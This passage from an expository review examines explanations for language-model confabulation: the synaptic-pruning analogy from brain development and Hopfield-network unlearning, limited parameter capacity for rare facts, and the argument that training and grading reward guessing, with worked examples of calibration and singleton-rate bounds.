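The idea that a network might confabulate less after losing connections comes partly from the study of the developing brain. Children have many more synapses (junctions through which one nerve cell signals to another) than adults do, and they lose the surplus while their memory and reasoning improve. A large language model might resemble a brain before this loss. The comparison can explain confabulation only if surplus synapses cause errors and removing them reduces those errors. Counts of synapses at each age cannot establish either point. Several small computer models provide more direct evidence, and most of it does not support the comparison.

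### How the brain loses synapses

Huttenlocher (1979), in *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex*, counted synapses in 21 brains from people who died at ages from newborn to 90. Newborns already had about as many synapses per cubic millimetre as adults. The density peaked between ages 1 and 2 at about 50% above the adult average, fell by about a third to the adult level by about 16, and then stayed level until the early seventies. *Rethinking schizophrenia in the context of normal neurodevelopment* points out that the timing was uncertain because only one of the brains came from a person aged between 7 and 25.

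In *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex* (2011), Petanjek, Judaš and colleagues examined more brains from the missing years. They counted spines, the small knobs on a nerve cell's branches where most excitatory signals arrive. Children had two to three times as many spines per length of branch as adults, which implies a loss of half to two-thirds. In one layer of the cortex, the density peaked between ages 2.5 and 7, then fell until about age 30. The main comparison for that layer still used a small sample, with 11 people aged between 15 months and 28 years and 16 people over 30.

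The two studies may disagree about the amount partly because they measured different things. The number of synapses per cubic millimetre also depends on how much space other tissue takes up. *Postnatal development of layer III pyramidal cells*, a study of marmosets, describes this problem. Petanjek and colleagues' measure is closer to a true count, because the branches of the cells they studied reach roughly their adult length by the age of three.

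According to the standard hypothesis, the brain first produces too many synapses, and the activity of the nerve cells then determines which survive. Microglia, the brain's immune cells, may remove some of the rest. *Microglia across evolution* reports that experiments in mice showed microglia engulfing synapses that immune proteins had tagged, and that mice lacking one of these proteins or its receptor kept excess synapses. Another review, *The role of microglia in early neurodevelopment*, reports that microglia mainly remove the synapses of less active cells.

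Newer experiments suggest that pruning can happen without microglia. O’Keeffe, Booker and colleagues (2025), in *Typical development of synaptic and neuronal properties can proceed without microglia*, studied mice that lacked microglia throughout life because of a genetic change. Spine density in the hippocampus was normal at 14 and 28 days after birth, and the connections from the two eyes had separated normally by day 10. *Lifelong absence of microglia alters hippocampal glutamatergic networks* also found normal numbers of synapses in such mice, although their hippocampal cells were less excitable.

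### Why a network might overgrow and then prune

In *Synaptic Pruning in Development*, Chechik, Meilijson and Ruppin (1998) studied a memory network with Hebbian synapses, in which each stored memory raises or lowers the strength of every synapse by a small amount. They found that if limited energy restricts the number and strength of synapses, the network remembers most when it grows too many and then deletes the weakest. For this kind of network, they also disproved the explanation that pruning helps by removing mistaken connections, which is much like what the view about loose associations would suggest.

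A simple signal-to-noise estimate shows why. Suppose each cell can sustain only 1,000 synapses, and synaptic strengths follow a bell curve centred on zero. A network that grows 2,000 synapses per cell and deletes the weaker half keeps about 93% of its capacity, because strong synapses carry most of the information. It can therefore store almost twice as many memories as a network that only ever grew 1,000 per cell. Deleting half of the synapses at random would leave only about 50% of the capacity. Pruning makes good use of a limited number of synapses, but the network would store even more if it kept all 2,000 per cell.

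Chechik, Meilijson and Ruppin reached this conclusion in a follow-up paper, *Neuronal Regulation Implements Efficient Synaptic Pruning*, where they calculated that with no limit on synapses, the original unpruned network is best. Their main question was how a brain could delete its weakest synapses without comparing them all. In their model, synapses gradually lose strength, and each cell compensates by multiplying the strength of all its incoming synapses by the same factor. For example, if a cell has two equally active synapses with strengths of 1.0 and 0.1, and each loses 0.05, the cell multiplies both by 1.1 to restore the original total of 1.1. This strengthens the strong synapse to 1.045 and leaves the weak one at 0.055, almost half its original strength. The weak synapse disappears after a few more rounds.

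Chechik and colleagues simulated this process in a network of 800 cells that stored 200 memories. Recall stayed good even after the process deleted many of the synapses, while random deletion ruined recall once about 20% were gone. Among the pruning settings, those that removed 40% to 60% of the synapses worked best, but this doesn't mean that the pruned network recalled more than the intact one.

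### Unlearning false memories

A procedure for weakening false memories in a Hopfield network is the closest formal counterpart to the idea that removing loose associations reduces confabulation. A Hopfield network stores a pattern μ of +1s and −1s by adding μᵢμⱼ to the strength of the connection between every pair of units i and j. When the network starts from part of a pattern, its units switch between +1 and −1 until they settle into a stable state, usually the stored pattern that most resembles the starting state.

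Some stable states match no stored pattern. In *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983) describe a network that stores "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey", where grey resembles black and white equally. The network can then settle on "Walter, grey", a plausible combination that it never stored.

To weaken such states, Hopfield and colleagues started the network from random states, let it settle, and then partly reversed the learning rule for whatever state it had reached. Each step subtracted ε μᵢμⱼ from each connection, with ε set to 0.01, which is a hundredth of the change made by learning a pattern. They tested this on a network of 32 units with five stored patterns. At first, the most accessible pattern attracted about three times as many random starting states as the least accessible one. Unlearning reduced that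 ratio to 1.4, and the network also settled on false memories less often. A later paper, *Unlearning Increases the Storage Capacity of Content Addressable Memories*, reports that an unlearning procedure substantially increases how much such a network can store. But too much unlearning eventually destroys the real memories.

These results support the claim that weakening some of a memory's associations can improve it. They are weaker evidence for pruning, because unlearning adjusts the strengths of connections without deleting any. Hopfield and colleagues also tried clipping the connection strengths and adding a threshold, but neither produced an equivalent improvement, and they suggest this is because both lacked feedback about which states the network actually reaches. Pruning by size also lacks this feedback, because it uses only the weights.

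Crick and Mitchison (1983), in *The function of dream sleep*, independently proposed that the brain does something similar during rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when most vivid dreams occur. On their hypothesis, the sleeping brain cuts itself off from most input, random signals from the brain stem activate unwanted patterns, and the synapses that support those patterns weaken. They repeated Hopfield and colleagues' simulations and confirmed the main results, but called their own theory tentative. They expected a network that had stored too many patterns, or patterns that overlapped too much, to produce bizarre associations, repeat the same few outputs, or respond to inputs that should evoke no response. This agrees with the interference calculations for linear memories, and it makes too little storage capacity at least as likely a cause of false memories as too much.

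### Pruning a network until it hallucinates

The best evidence for the analogy comes from a simulation of hearing voices in schizophrenia. Hoffman and McGlashan (1997), in *Synaptic Elimination, Neurodevelopment, and the Mechanism of Hallucinated “Voices” in Schizophrenia*, trained a network of 148 units to recognise 30 words from simplified sound codes. The network kept a copy of its previous internal state, so it could use earlier words to interpret an unclear one. After training it on 256 sentences, they tested it on 23 new ones with some of the sound information missing. They put silent pauses between the sentences and counted any word the network produced during a pause as a hallucination.

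They then set the weakest of the 1,600 connections in the network's working memory to zero. The share of words it recognised rose from 67% to 91% as they removed up to 64% of these connections, and it stopped mistaking one word for another. Recognition got worse with more pruning, and when between 80% and 95% of the connections were gone, the network began to output a word during silence. The word was always "won't", and it appeared only after nouns that it had followed in training. The learned association between these nouns and "won't" had become strong enough to produce the word without any sound.

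Removing whole units had different effects. When Hoffman and McGlashan disabled the 5% to 7% of memory-storage units that received the most activation, recognition improved. Disabling units at random did not help, and neither method produced hallucinations.

This is the only one of these models in which pruning made the network more accurate. The improvement may depend on how little the network had learned. With 1,600 memory connections and only 256 training sentences, many of its small weights could have reflected accidents of the training set. Large language models have much more training text for their size, so their small weights may contain more useful information. The network's hallucinations also resemble faithfulness errors more than factuality errors, because it reported a word that was not in its input and stored no facts about the world.

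The apparent match with the brain is weak too. McGlashan and Hoffman (2000), in *Schizophrenia as a Disorder of Developmentally Reduced Synaptic Connectivity*, converted the model's lost connections into lost synapses by assuming that stronger connections contain more synapses. Since the deleted connections were weak, removing 64% of them amounted to losing about 30% of the synapses. Hallucinations began when synapse loss exceeded 40%. The 30% figure is close to the loss of a third that Huttenlocher measured, and McGlashan and Hoffman took such agreement as support for the model. But later counts by Petanjek and colleagues imply that healthy adults have lost half or more of their spines, which would put them in the range where the model hallucinates.

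Even if the model is right about schizophrenia, it links hallucinations to having too few synapses. An unpruned network made mistakes when the sound was unclear, but it never reported a word during silence.

### Confabulation in people

Human confabulation, unlike hearing voices, is a disorder of memory, and it usually follows brain damage. It is common in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1, often after years of heavy drinking. It can also follow a burst aneurysm in an artery that supplies part of the frontal lobes. A patient who has been in hospital for weeks might sincerely describe going to the office yesterday. Such stories often contain real memories from another time.

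Neuropsychologists usually attribute confabulation to poor memory combined with damage to the frontal systems that check whether a memory is correct and relevant to the present. Memory loss alone does not explain it, because many people with severe amnesia say that they do not remember. Since the usual explanation does not involve surplus synapses, a closer parallel in a language model would be weak recall combined with a failure to abstain.

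The pruning models cannot test that parallel, because they have no comparable way to check a memory. A Hopfield network always settles on some state, so it has no output that means "don't know". Hoffman and McGlashan's network was able to output nothing when no word was a clear best match, but that fixed rule did not prevent it from reporting "won't".

### How far the analogy holds

The brain removes synapses over many years while a person is still learning, so the remaining ones can adjust, whereas developers usually prune a language model after training. Some then retrain it so the remaining weights can compensate. Unlike the brain, a model that starts training with all its parameters has no period of overgrowth. Hoffman and McGlashan also pruned their network after training, so their simulation resembles the pruning of a language model more than the development of a child.

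The brain also uses local activity to select synapses, whereas the simplest way to prune a language model is to rank its weights by size and delete the smallest. The two methods may still give similar results. In Chechik and colleagues' model, each cell adjusted only its own synapses, and the result was close to that of the best possible deletion of weak synapses.

A more serious problem is that a connection can be weak even when the memories that share it are strong. Every memory in a Hopfield network changes every connection. If two memories each add 1 to a connection and two others each subtract 1, its strength is zero even though all four memories are strong. Similarly, a language model doesn't store a rare fact in a separate small set of weak weights that a developer could delete. Removing small weights slightly disturbs many memories, and the faintest ones are likely to fail first.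 Pruning could therefore cause a model to make errors about facts it could barely produce before.

It is also unclear which of the two networks has the surplus of parameters. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay, very loosely estimates the human brain at the equivalent of 100 trillion parameters, about a thousand times as many as GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The essay argues that this surplus helps people to generalise, and proposes training much larger language models on less text. According to the essay, these models would remember few facts, so the proposal would not obviously reduce factual errors. Still, the same comparison with the brain can lead to the opposite advice about size.

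The analogy still gives one testable prediction, that there is a best amount of pruning. If Hoffman and McGlashan's result carries over to language models, pruning should make false statements less common at first and more common once developers remove too many weights, so a moderately pruned model should make fewer of them than the original. Chechik and colleagues' result implies that the pruned model should do better than a model that had the smaller number of weights from the start, but no better than the original. Only an improvement over the original would support the claim that surplus parameters cause confabulation.

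A fair test would also count abstentions and correct answers, and would compare pruning with random deletion of the same number of weights to show whether the choice of weights matters. The small networks are not a reliable guide to the best amount of pruning, because even the figure of 64% for connections fell to about 30% when McGlashan and Hoffman converted it into synapses.

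## The view that models have too little room for rare facts

The opposite explanation is that language models have too few parameters for the facts in their training text, so pruning should increase confabulation. On this view, a model stores common facts reliably but has to fill in plausible details for rare ones.

### Surplus and shortage in the same model

Whether a network has too many parameters depends on how much it has to store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on sequences of random tokens and found that one with 6.9 million parameters could store about 25 million bits. Each sequence contained 704 bits, so the network could store about 36,000 sequences. It had more parameters than it needed for a dataset of 10,000 sequences and far too few for a dataset of a million.

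Large language models are usually trained on more text than they can store. Morris and colleagues describe a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes. At their estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about a two-thousandth of that. The comparison exaggerates the shortage, because much of the text is repetitive or follows rules. A network can store a rule of grammar once and apply it in millions of sentences, whereas an obscure botanist's birthplace helps to predict only the few sentences that mention it.

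*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formalises this contrast in a mathematical model of text, where grammar has a fixed number of parameters but the number of facts keeps growing as the text gets longer. The paper treats training as compression, since a network that predicts text better can encode it in fewer bits. With limited storage, a network saves the most bits by learning grammar first, then common facts and finally rare ones. It can therefore have more than enough parameters for grammar but too few for rare facts.

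Developers also seem able to compress skills further than facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, notes that small models have caught up with much larger older ones on reasoning tests, then looks for the same trend in answers to 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. Across 100 open models, accuracy on these questions rose by 0.0013 a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If facts had become as compressible as skills, accuracy should have risen by 0.0129 a month.

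A network may also fail to learn rare material that it has the capacity to represent. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained networks of different widths on 32 tasks, some common and some rare. The narrow networks briefly encoded a rare task after each batch of its examples, then lost it as updates for the common tasks overwrote it. The wide networks had already learned the common tasks well, so those tasks caused only weak updates and the networks retained the rare task until its next appearance. Interference causes this forgetting, as in the view about loose associations, but extra parameters reduce the interference.

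### How many bits a parameter holds

One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so a fact with D equally likely values takes log₂ D bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used this to measure how much knowledge a model can store. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and a work city determined by the employer. A birth date had 67,200 possible values, so it took 16 bits, while an employer took 8. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which reuses the design, puts a person's whole record at about 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

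Allen-Zhu and Li turned these records into short biographies with varied wording and trained models on them from scratch. They used each model's predictions to calculate a lower bound on the information it had stored. Models of many sizes and shapes reached about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, the figure fell to about 1 bit. It fell by a further factor of 20 when useless text made up seven-eighths of the training tokens.

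Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences, which gave them nothing to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. They measured how many bits were saved by using the trained model to encode the sequences, and increased the number of sequences until the total saving stopped rising. Most of their models levelled off between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers for the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

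The 3.6-bit figure covers all the information in fixed strings, which the model only has to continue token by token, while the 2-bit figure covers only the names and attributes in the biographies. The models trained on the biographies also had to learn the sentences around those facts, and to store the facts so that they could be recovered from differently worded text. The 2-bit figure is therefore more relevant for estimating how many facts a chatbot can hold, though it is too high for facts that the training text mentions only a few times.

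Later estimates also vary with the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for models that memorised random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that a small set of weights added to a frozen Qwen2.5-1.5B model stored at least 2.0 bits per added parameter.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies underestimated capacity by training models too briefly and tuning their settings too little. The team looked for the narrowest one-layer network that could learn every fact in a random set, showing it each fact up to 40,000 times. Across sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

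The parameter count behind this apparently much larger capacity leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token. Every person or place in these experiments had its own token, so the table grew with the set of facts. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of facts N, the table has on the order of N log N parameters. N random facts also contain on the order of N log N bits, so the result is compatible with a constant number of bits per parameter. A real model has a fixed vocabulary and cannot add a token for each obscure person.

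### From bits to facts

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters holds 2 billion bits. If each fact takes 50 bits, about as much as one invented person's record, the model has room for 40 million facts. It has room for 20 million if each fact appears 100 times in training, and for only a million if seven-eighths of the training text is also useless.

Such totals do not clearly show that large models are short of room. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. Their estimate assumes that these 20.5 billion words contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or about 0.7 bits per word. By contrast, *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that memorising all of Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take a trillion parameters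 and 100 passes through the data. Basareh and colleagues point out that recall in that study was still improving up to about 1,000 passes, so longer training might reduce the number of parameters needed.

A trillion parameters at 2 bits each would hold 40 billion facts of 50 bits. For the largest models, a shortage of room for rare facts is therefore easier to explain by how rarely most facts appear than by total storage. Concept frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the concept at rank k appears in proportion to 1/k^α. *Predictable Confabulations* estimates α at 1.23 from 65,026 scholarly concepts. With that exponent, a concept at ten times the rank appears about 17 times less often. The table applies this exponent to an imaginary training text in which a million facts each appear at least 1,000 times.

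| Mentions in the text | Facts with at least that many | Share of all facts mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 0.4% |
| 100 | 6.5 million | 2% |
| 10 | 42 million | 15% |
| 1 | 275 million | 100% |

A model that stored the 40 million most common facts would leave out about 235 million others, nearly all with fewer than ten mentions. The omitted facts make up 85% of the total but, if the same law holds for the most common facts, less than 1% of all mentions, so leaving them out barely raises the training loss. In practice, a billion-parameter model would probably store fewer than 40 million, because only a million of these facts appear often enough for the model to reach 2 bits per parameter in a single pass.

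A larger model can recall facts further down the ranking, but the gain may not be proportional to its size. *Predictable Confabulations* found that recall improved with model size and topic frequency. It also derives a cutoff in the ranking from its signal-to-noise account of recall. If the signal is proportional to frequency and the noise falls with the square root of the parameter count P, the rank of the rarest fact that the model can recall grows as P^0.41. A model with ten times as many parameters would then recall only 2.6 times as many facts, rather than the ten times as many expected if storage were the only limit.

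### Ignorance and false assertion

The main objection to this view is that limited room explains why a model lacks a fact, but not why it confidently gives a false answer. A model that stored 40 million facts and abstained on everything else would lack many facts, such as the botanist's birthplace, but it would not confabulate.

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, prove that limited memory causes errors even on facts that a model has seen. They consider N questions with K equally likely answers each. A learner sees M of the answers, keeps at most B bits about them and then has to answer any of the N questions. Its error rate is at least

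(M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

where δ(r) is the lowest possible error rate on the seen questions when the learner has r bits for each. The rest of the formula covers guesses about questions whose answers it never saw.

With ten possible answers, storing a fact exactly takes 3.32 bits, so 160 bits hold 48 facts. Suppose the learner sees 500. If it stores 48 exactly and guesses the rest, it gets about 93 right. The best code instead spreads the 160 bits over all 500 facts, and gets about 174 right and 326 wrong. If only right answers count, storing partial information about every fact is better than storing a few facts exactly.

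Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they taught invented facts to existing models. Errors on those facts rose as more were taught, and adding trainable weights delayed the rise. But neither the formula nor the experiment gives credit for abstaining, so they do not answer the objection.

### False acceptance as efficient storage

Guo and Li (2026) give a better answer in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* by studying a model that can reject claims. They assume a very large set of plausible claims, of which a small number, chosen at random, are true. Training includes all the true claims, and the model then assigns every claim a confidence between 0 and 1. The model's memory is the amount of information its parameters hold about which claims are true.

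Their theorem gives the least memory that the model needs per fact, for any chosen limits on its errors:

minimum of KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N)

μ_K is the distribution of confidence over true claims and μ_N the distribution over false ones. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how much one distribution differs from another. The result is exact in the limit as the number of facts grows and the share of claims that are true approaches zero. If the model accepts every fact and a share ε of the false claims, it needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per fact.

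For example, a model with 5 bits per fact that accepts every true claim must also accept about one false claim in 32. If the claims are about birthdays, each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so the model accepts the right date along with about 11 wrong ones.

A model could avoid these errors by storing fewer facts, each exactly, but exact storage takes more memory when there are many false claims to rule out. With a billion plausible claims for every fact, picking out the true ones exactly takes about 31 bits per fact. A model with only 10 bits per fact could store about a third of the facts exactly, or it could accept all of them along with about one false claim in a thousand. Bloom filters, a common data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set, work the second way.

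Guo and Li also prove that this is the best choice under log loss, a standard training penalty that grows steeply for confident errors. The optimal model gives every fact the same high confidence, and it gives a fraction of the false claims that same confidence and the rest zero. No confidence threshold can separate the accepted falsehoods from the facts. This is the strongest reply to the objection because it shows that a shortage of memory leads directly to confident errors.

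However, a model that need not accept every fact could make far fewer of these errors. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower limit on the share of false claims accepted by a model that accepts a share α of the facts. With R bits per fact, the limit is 2^(−(R + h(α))/α), where h(α) = −α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂(1 − α). The table shows the limit for a few cases.

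| Bits per fact | Accepting all facts | Accepting 90% | Accepting 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.00002% |

At 5 bits per fact, forgetting half of the facts can reduce false acceptances by a factor of 128. Raising the threshold of a model that is optimal under log loss would not achieve this, because such a model gives the same score to its facts and to the falsehoods it accepts. The developer would have to train the model to store facts differently. Limited memory therefore forces a trade-off between forgetting facts and accepting falsehoods, and the training objective determines which the model does.

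### How far the theorem applies

Guo and Li tested the prediction on small transformers with 8,767 to 33,085 parameters, which learned to tell 15,145 random strings of letters from all other strings. The models gave some false strings the same high confidence as the true ones, and the middle-sized model stored about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum. When the researchers gave more weight to recognising true strings, false acceptances rose sharply. They found similar results after fine-tuning a model with 2 billion parameters on 10,000 invented ID numbers or real ISBNs, the identifying numbers of books.

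These experiments match the theorem's conditions more closely than ordinary training does. In the experiments, the facts follow no pattern, every unseen claim is false, and the training data includes labeled false claims, which pretraining text lacks. Real-world facts often follow patterns, and many true claims never appear in the training text.

It is also uncertain how many bits a frontier model has for each rare fact. Guo and Li argue that the number is far lower than the parameter count suggests, because grammar and reasoning take up memory first and common training methods discourage memorisation. Xu and colleagues show mathematically that rules and isolated facts compete for the same memory. Both arguments are plausible, but neither paper measures the bits available per rare fact in a frontier model.

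The theorem also concerns judging claims one at a time, which differs from answering a question. A person has only one birthday, so in the example with 5 bits per fact, where about 12 dates would look equally true, a model that compared the dates could detect the conflict and abstain. A shortage of room can explain why the model cannot identify the right date, but not why it states one of the twelve with confidence.

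## The view that training and grading reward guessing

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, 2025) offers an explanation of why a model that cannot identify the right answer guesses instead of abstaining. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, and some text states facts that the model has no way of knowing, so a good imitation includes made-up facts. Post-training could teach the model to abstain instead, but most tests give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score of zero, so developers who want high scores have little reason to do this. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

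The 2025 paper begins with a question about Kalai's own birthday. The researchers told DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, to give the date only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

### From writing statements to judging them

The mathematical part of the argument compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can also be used for judging, because the probability it gives a statement can serve as a score. OpenAI proves that a calibrated model that often misjudges validity must also often write invalid statements. This result is useful because researchers already know a lot about why classifiers, which make this kind of judgment, make mistakes.

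Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The training text comes from a source that produces only valid statements, and p(x) is the probability that the source produces statement x. After pretraining, the model writes x with probability p̂(x). Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in E.

OpenAI calls the judging task Is-It-Valid. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The model accepts a statement if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of test statements on which this verdict is wrong. The theorem is:

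err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid statements. The term δ measures miscalibration. If A is the set of statements that the model accepts, δ is the difference between p̂(A), the probability that the model writes something in A, and p(A), the probability that the source does.

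In the proof, 2 × err_iiv equals the share of errors the model accepts plus the share of valid statements it rejects, because the test is half valid statements and half errors.

- Suppose the model accepts k errors, which is a share of k/|E|. It writes each of them with a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes accepted errors at least k/|E| of the time.
- The share of valid statements that the model rejects is the probability that the source produces something outside A. This is at most δ more than the probability that the model writes something outside A. That probability covers rejected errors and rejected valid statements, and the valid ones contribute at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less.

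Adding the two shares gives at most err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges into the theorem.

For example, suppose a source mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and the training text includes 800 of them. There are 1,000 valid claims and 364,000 errors. A model could give the 800 known birthdays their correct probabilities and spread the remaining 20% evenly over every date for the other 200 people. Each of those claims then has a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold, so the model classifies them all as errors, including the 200 that are valid. It thus misclassifies 20% of the valid claims, or 10% of the whole test. With δ at zero, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 10% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because one in 365 of its guesses about the 200 people is right.

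### Why pretraining favours calibration

A different model could avoid all errors by reciting only the 800 known birthdays. It would write statements in A 100% of the time, compared with 80% for the source, so δ would be 0.2 and the theorem would no longer require any errors. A model that always answers "I don't know" avoids errors in a similar way. The theorem therefore applies in practice only if pretraining keeps δ small.

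OpenAI argues that pretraining should make δ small because it minimises cross-entropy, a penalty equal to the average of −log p̂(x) over the training distribution. Suppose a developer multiplies the model's probability for every statement in A by a factor s, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At s = 1, the penalty changes at the rate p̂(A) − p(A), and the size of this difference is δ. If δ is not zero, a small change to s in one direction reduces the penalty, so a network that can make this adjustment should end up with a small δ. The model that recites 800 birthdays has an infinite penalty because it gives zero probability to a fifth of what the source produces.

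This form of calibration is weaker than the usual one because it concerns only one threshold. The evidence that real base models have it is indirect. OpenAI reproduces charts for GPT-4 in which confidence matched accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. But the charts cover multiple-choice questions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which began this line of work, points out that calibration on such a test differs from calibration over the statements a model writes.

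### Facts that appear only once

Turning the theorem into a prediction requires knowing how hard the judging task is. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, it is impossible to do better than chance on people the training text never mentions, so the error rate depends on how often such people come up. Nobody can count missing facts directly, but a method I. J. Good published in 1953, building on Alan Turing's work, estimates how common they are from the facts that appear exactly once.

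Suppose someone removes one statement at random from the training text. The rest of the text will lack that statement's fact exactly when the fact was a singleton. The share of singletons therefore estimates how often one more statement from the same source would contain a new fact. On average, this estimate exceeds the true figure by at most 1/N for a text with N statements.

Suppose a text contains 1,000 birthday statements, in which 20 celebrities appear 40 times each and 200 other people appear once. The people who appear once make up 91% of the people but only 20% of the statements. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people who are not in the text. A calibrated base model should therefore err on roughly 20% of birthday questions, provided people come up in the questions as often as they do in the source.

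OpenAI's singleton bound makes this exact. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked uniformly at random and independently of the others. The training text answers each question with some fixed probability and otherwise contains "I don't know". With N training examples, the error rate satisfies the following inequality at least 99% of the time:

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

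Here sr is the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by N. The smallest number of wrong answers to any question is m, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for chance variation in the sample. If 20% of a billion examples are singletons and δ is zero, the bound is 19%. With a million examples it falls to about 8%, and with ten thousand it is below zero, so the result is informative only for very large texts.

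The proof in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats answers missing from the training text as if they were picked at random after training ended, which is valid because training cannot depend on them. The expected misclassification rate for each missing fact is then one half, whatever the model does. Doubling this rate, as the general theorem does, gives the Good–Turing estimate.

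OpenAI also describes a learner that nearly reaches this bound while remembering every singleton perfectly, so the result doesn't imply that models get the singletons wrong. The learner makes errors only on questions that the training text never answered, where it guesses uniformly and abstains as often as the text does. With a large text and a 20% singleton rate, its error rate on birthdays is at most about 19.95%. The view that models lack room for rare facts predicts errors on the singletons too, so errors from the two causes could add together.

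The bound applies to every learning algorithm, so it does not depend on the number of parameters. Enlarging or pruning a network cannot reduce its error rate on patternless facts below this bound if the network stays calibrated. Adding text may not help much either. Kalai and Vempala note that in many power-law distributions, a constant fraction of entities appears exactly once however large the dataset grows, and that developers work hard to remove duplicates from training text.

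Real facts are less random than the theorem assumes. For instance, a person's name is a clue to their birthplace, and someone who eats the same lunch every day is easy to predict. Kalai and Vempala allow for some unevenness by multiplying one of the terms subtracted in their bound by a factor that grows with the unevenness, so the bound weakens as missing facts become easier to guess.

### Whether a badly calibrated model can avoid errors

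A model that avoids errors on patternless facts must be miscalibrated, but many miscalibrated models still make errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, identify a simpler condition for hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's original setting, which has no prompts. They define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. Since the training data contains no errors, a model that hallucinates must be innovating. They prove that a model that innovates also hallucinates, with high probability, because few unseen statements are true and the model cannot distinguish them from false ones.

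One of Kalai and Vempala's earlier bounds weakened as the training text grew, which left open the possibility that enough text would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava remove this dependence on size without the extra assumption that Kalai and Vempala had needed. More text can still reduce errors by making the model innovate less often, but a model that innovates still risks hallucinating, however much text it was trained on.

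The result depends on treating all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. A model that has learned addition can correctly give a sum that never appeared in its training text, so innovation is harmless when a rule determines the answer. A model can also abstain safely if "I don't know" appears in its training data, because saying it is then not innovation.

### Models too weak to represent a pattern

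Some errors concern questions whose answers do follow a pattern. The general theorem covers these as well, because a classifier can also fail when it is the wrong kind of model for the task. OpenAI writes opt(G) for the lowest misclassification rate that any model in a family G can reach, with the best possible parameters and threshold. Substituting it for err_iiv gives:

err ≥ 2 × opt(G) − |V|/|E| − δ

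With prompts, |V| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, and |E| the smallest number of errors. For multiple-choice questions with C options, one correct answer and no abstention, there is a cleaner bound that does not depend on calibration:

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt(G)

OpenAI illustrates this with the trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". It uses only the words "out of", so each completion gets the same probability in both sentences. Its misclassification rate is therefore at least one half, and with two options the bound means its error rate is also at least one half. No amount of training text would help, but a model that uses more of the sentence could get both right.

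Letter counting is a modern example. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The task is difficult partly because the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

This part of the theory is compatible with both earlier explanations. A network with too little storage for rare facts belongs to a family with a high opt(G). OpenAI also mentions models that could represent a concept but fit it badly after training, and interference between similar facts could cause such a poor fit. The theorem derives a minimum error rate from either problem, but it can't identify which problem a given model has. OpenAI lists further causes, including computationally hard questions, prompts unlike the training data,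 and falsehoods in the training text that the model copies.

### Testing the singleton bound

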